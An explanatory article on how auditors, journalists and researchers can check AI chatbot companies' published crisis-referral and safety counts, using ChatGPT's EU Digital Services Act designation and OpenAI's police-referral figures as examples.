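On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot the EU designated a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. ChatGPT was already subject to the act's general reporting rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, including assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It will also need an independent audit every year.

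None of this guarantees that a report will include a count of crisis referrals. Apart from staff training, OpenAI describes the measures in its EU reports as actions that affect access to information or people's ability to use the service. A hotline banner restricts neither, so the template probably doesn't cover it.

The new rules on researcher access may be more useful. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and to judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. A study of how often ChatGPT misses users in crisis seems to qualify. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI's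 risk assessment must cover.

### What an auditor needs to see

To check a count, an auditor needs the original event logs rather than a summary spreadsheet, along with the code that totals the events, the dated definition and the record of changes. The auditor also needs a list of every system that can trigger an intervention. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, matching against known material and user reports. An auditor who saw only the classifiers' logs could miss every intervention triggered another way.

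The auditor should then check the count for referrals that were wrongly included and for referrals that are missing. For the first check, the auditor picks 500 counted referrals at random and finds the user's message and the notice behind each one. This catches duplicates, employees' test accounts and events from the wrong year. To catch missing referrals, the auditor picks 500 conversations in which a hotline number appeared and checks that the total includes them. Even if it includes all 500, up to about 0.6% of such conversations could still be missing from the count.

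To check precision and recall, the auditor needs the sampling plan, the reviewers' instructions and their original judgements. The auditor's own experts should judge some of the conversations again without seeing those judgements. The auditor should also draw part of the sample, because a company that picks every conversation could leave out the embarrassing ones. The child safety audits under Adam's Law don't cover the referral count, so a company would have to commission this work separately.

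Complaints are another check on recall. Suppose product A's owner claims a recall of 95%, but users and parents report 100 missed cases from the same week and reviewers confirm them. The detector flagged 3,197 users. If precision was 41%, the top of its range, about 1,311 of them were at risk. Recall can then be at most 1,311 / (1,311 + 100), or about 93%, so the claim is probably false. Agarwal and colleagues show that this kind of limit holds however unrepresentative the complainants are, because unreported cases could only lower recall further.

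The method has two weaknesses. A lack of complaints doesn't prove that the banner appeared when it should have, since a person in crisis who didn't see it may not know one should have appeared. A company can also keep the number of confirmed cases low by ignoring reports. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin in September 2025 and used it to report harmful replies from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded to one of the 20 reports.

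Agarwal and colleagues also recommend that companies declare a target in advance, because without one nobody can show that a company fell short. Product A's owner could announce in December that it aims for a recall of at least 80% the following year. A cautious company might publish a very low target, so the published target should be the same one its own teams work towards.

### Checks that outsiders can make

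Journalists and researchers without access can still find many mistakes. The simplest check is arithmetic. Multiplying a rate by its denominator should give the published count, and monthly totals of referrals issued should add up to the yearly total. Product A's count, precision and recall together imply about 1,500 users at risk. If the company had also published a prevalence of 1%, or 10,000 users, at least one of its figures would be wrong or would use a different definition.

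Outsiders can also check whether a denominator is plausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues found that residents, all active businesses and an average month's foreign tourists together total only 28.5 million. Google attributes possible overcounting to privacy limits that make it hard to recognise one person on several devices. If a chatbot company overcounted its users by the same factor, its reported activation rate per user would be about 40% too low.

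A company that operates in California, Oregon and Washington will publish three referral counts, which outsiders can compare. The counts may legitimately differ, but identical counts would suggest that the company used one worldwide figure for all three states. Outsiders can also check a stated display rule by using test accounts to measure how long a banner takes to reappear.

### Questions for a reader with a published count

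A reader can ask the questions below about any published count. The answers are for OpenAI's statement, reported by Rijo, that it made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

| Question | Answer for OpenAI's police referrals |
|---|---|
| What has to happen for the count to rise by one? | OpenAI tells the authorities about a user, but it doesn't define one referral |
| Can one case count more than once? | Unknown, for example if OpenAI informs two police forces about the same person |
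| Which period and places are included? | July to September 2026, with no breakdown by country |
| How much use does the count come from? | Not published |
| How many cases were false alarms, and how many did the company miss? | Not published |
| Did the detector or the threshold change? | OpenAI has strengthened its protocols since 2025, and users no longer need to name a target, method and time |
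| Has anyone outside the company checked the count? | There is no sign of it, only links to two news reports about individual cases |

Readers could estimate the fourth answer themselves. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 200 referrals would be one for every four million weekly users. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the user figure is about a year older than the referrals and the calculation compares a quarterly number with a weekly one.

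OpenAI could answer the first four questions in a footnote to its planned Community Safety Report. The fifth would take more work, because someone would also have to review a sample of the cases that OpenAI did not refer.
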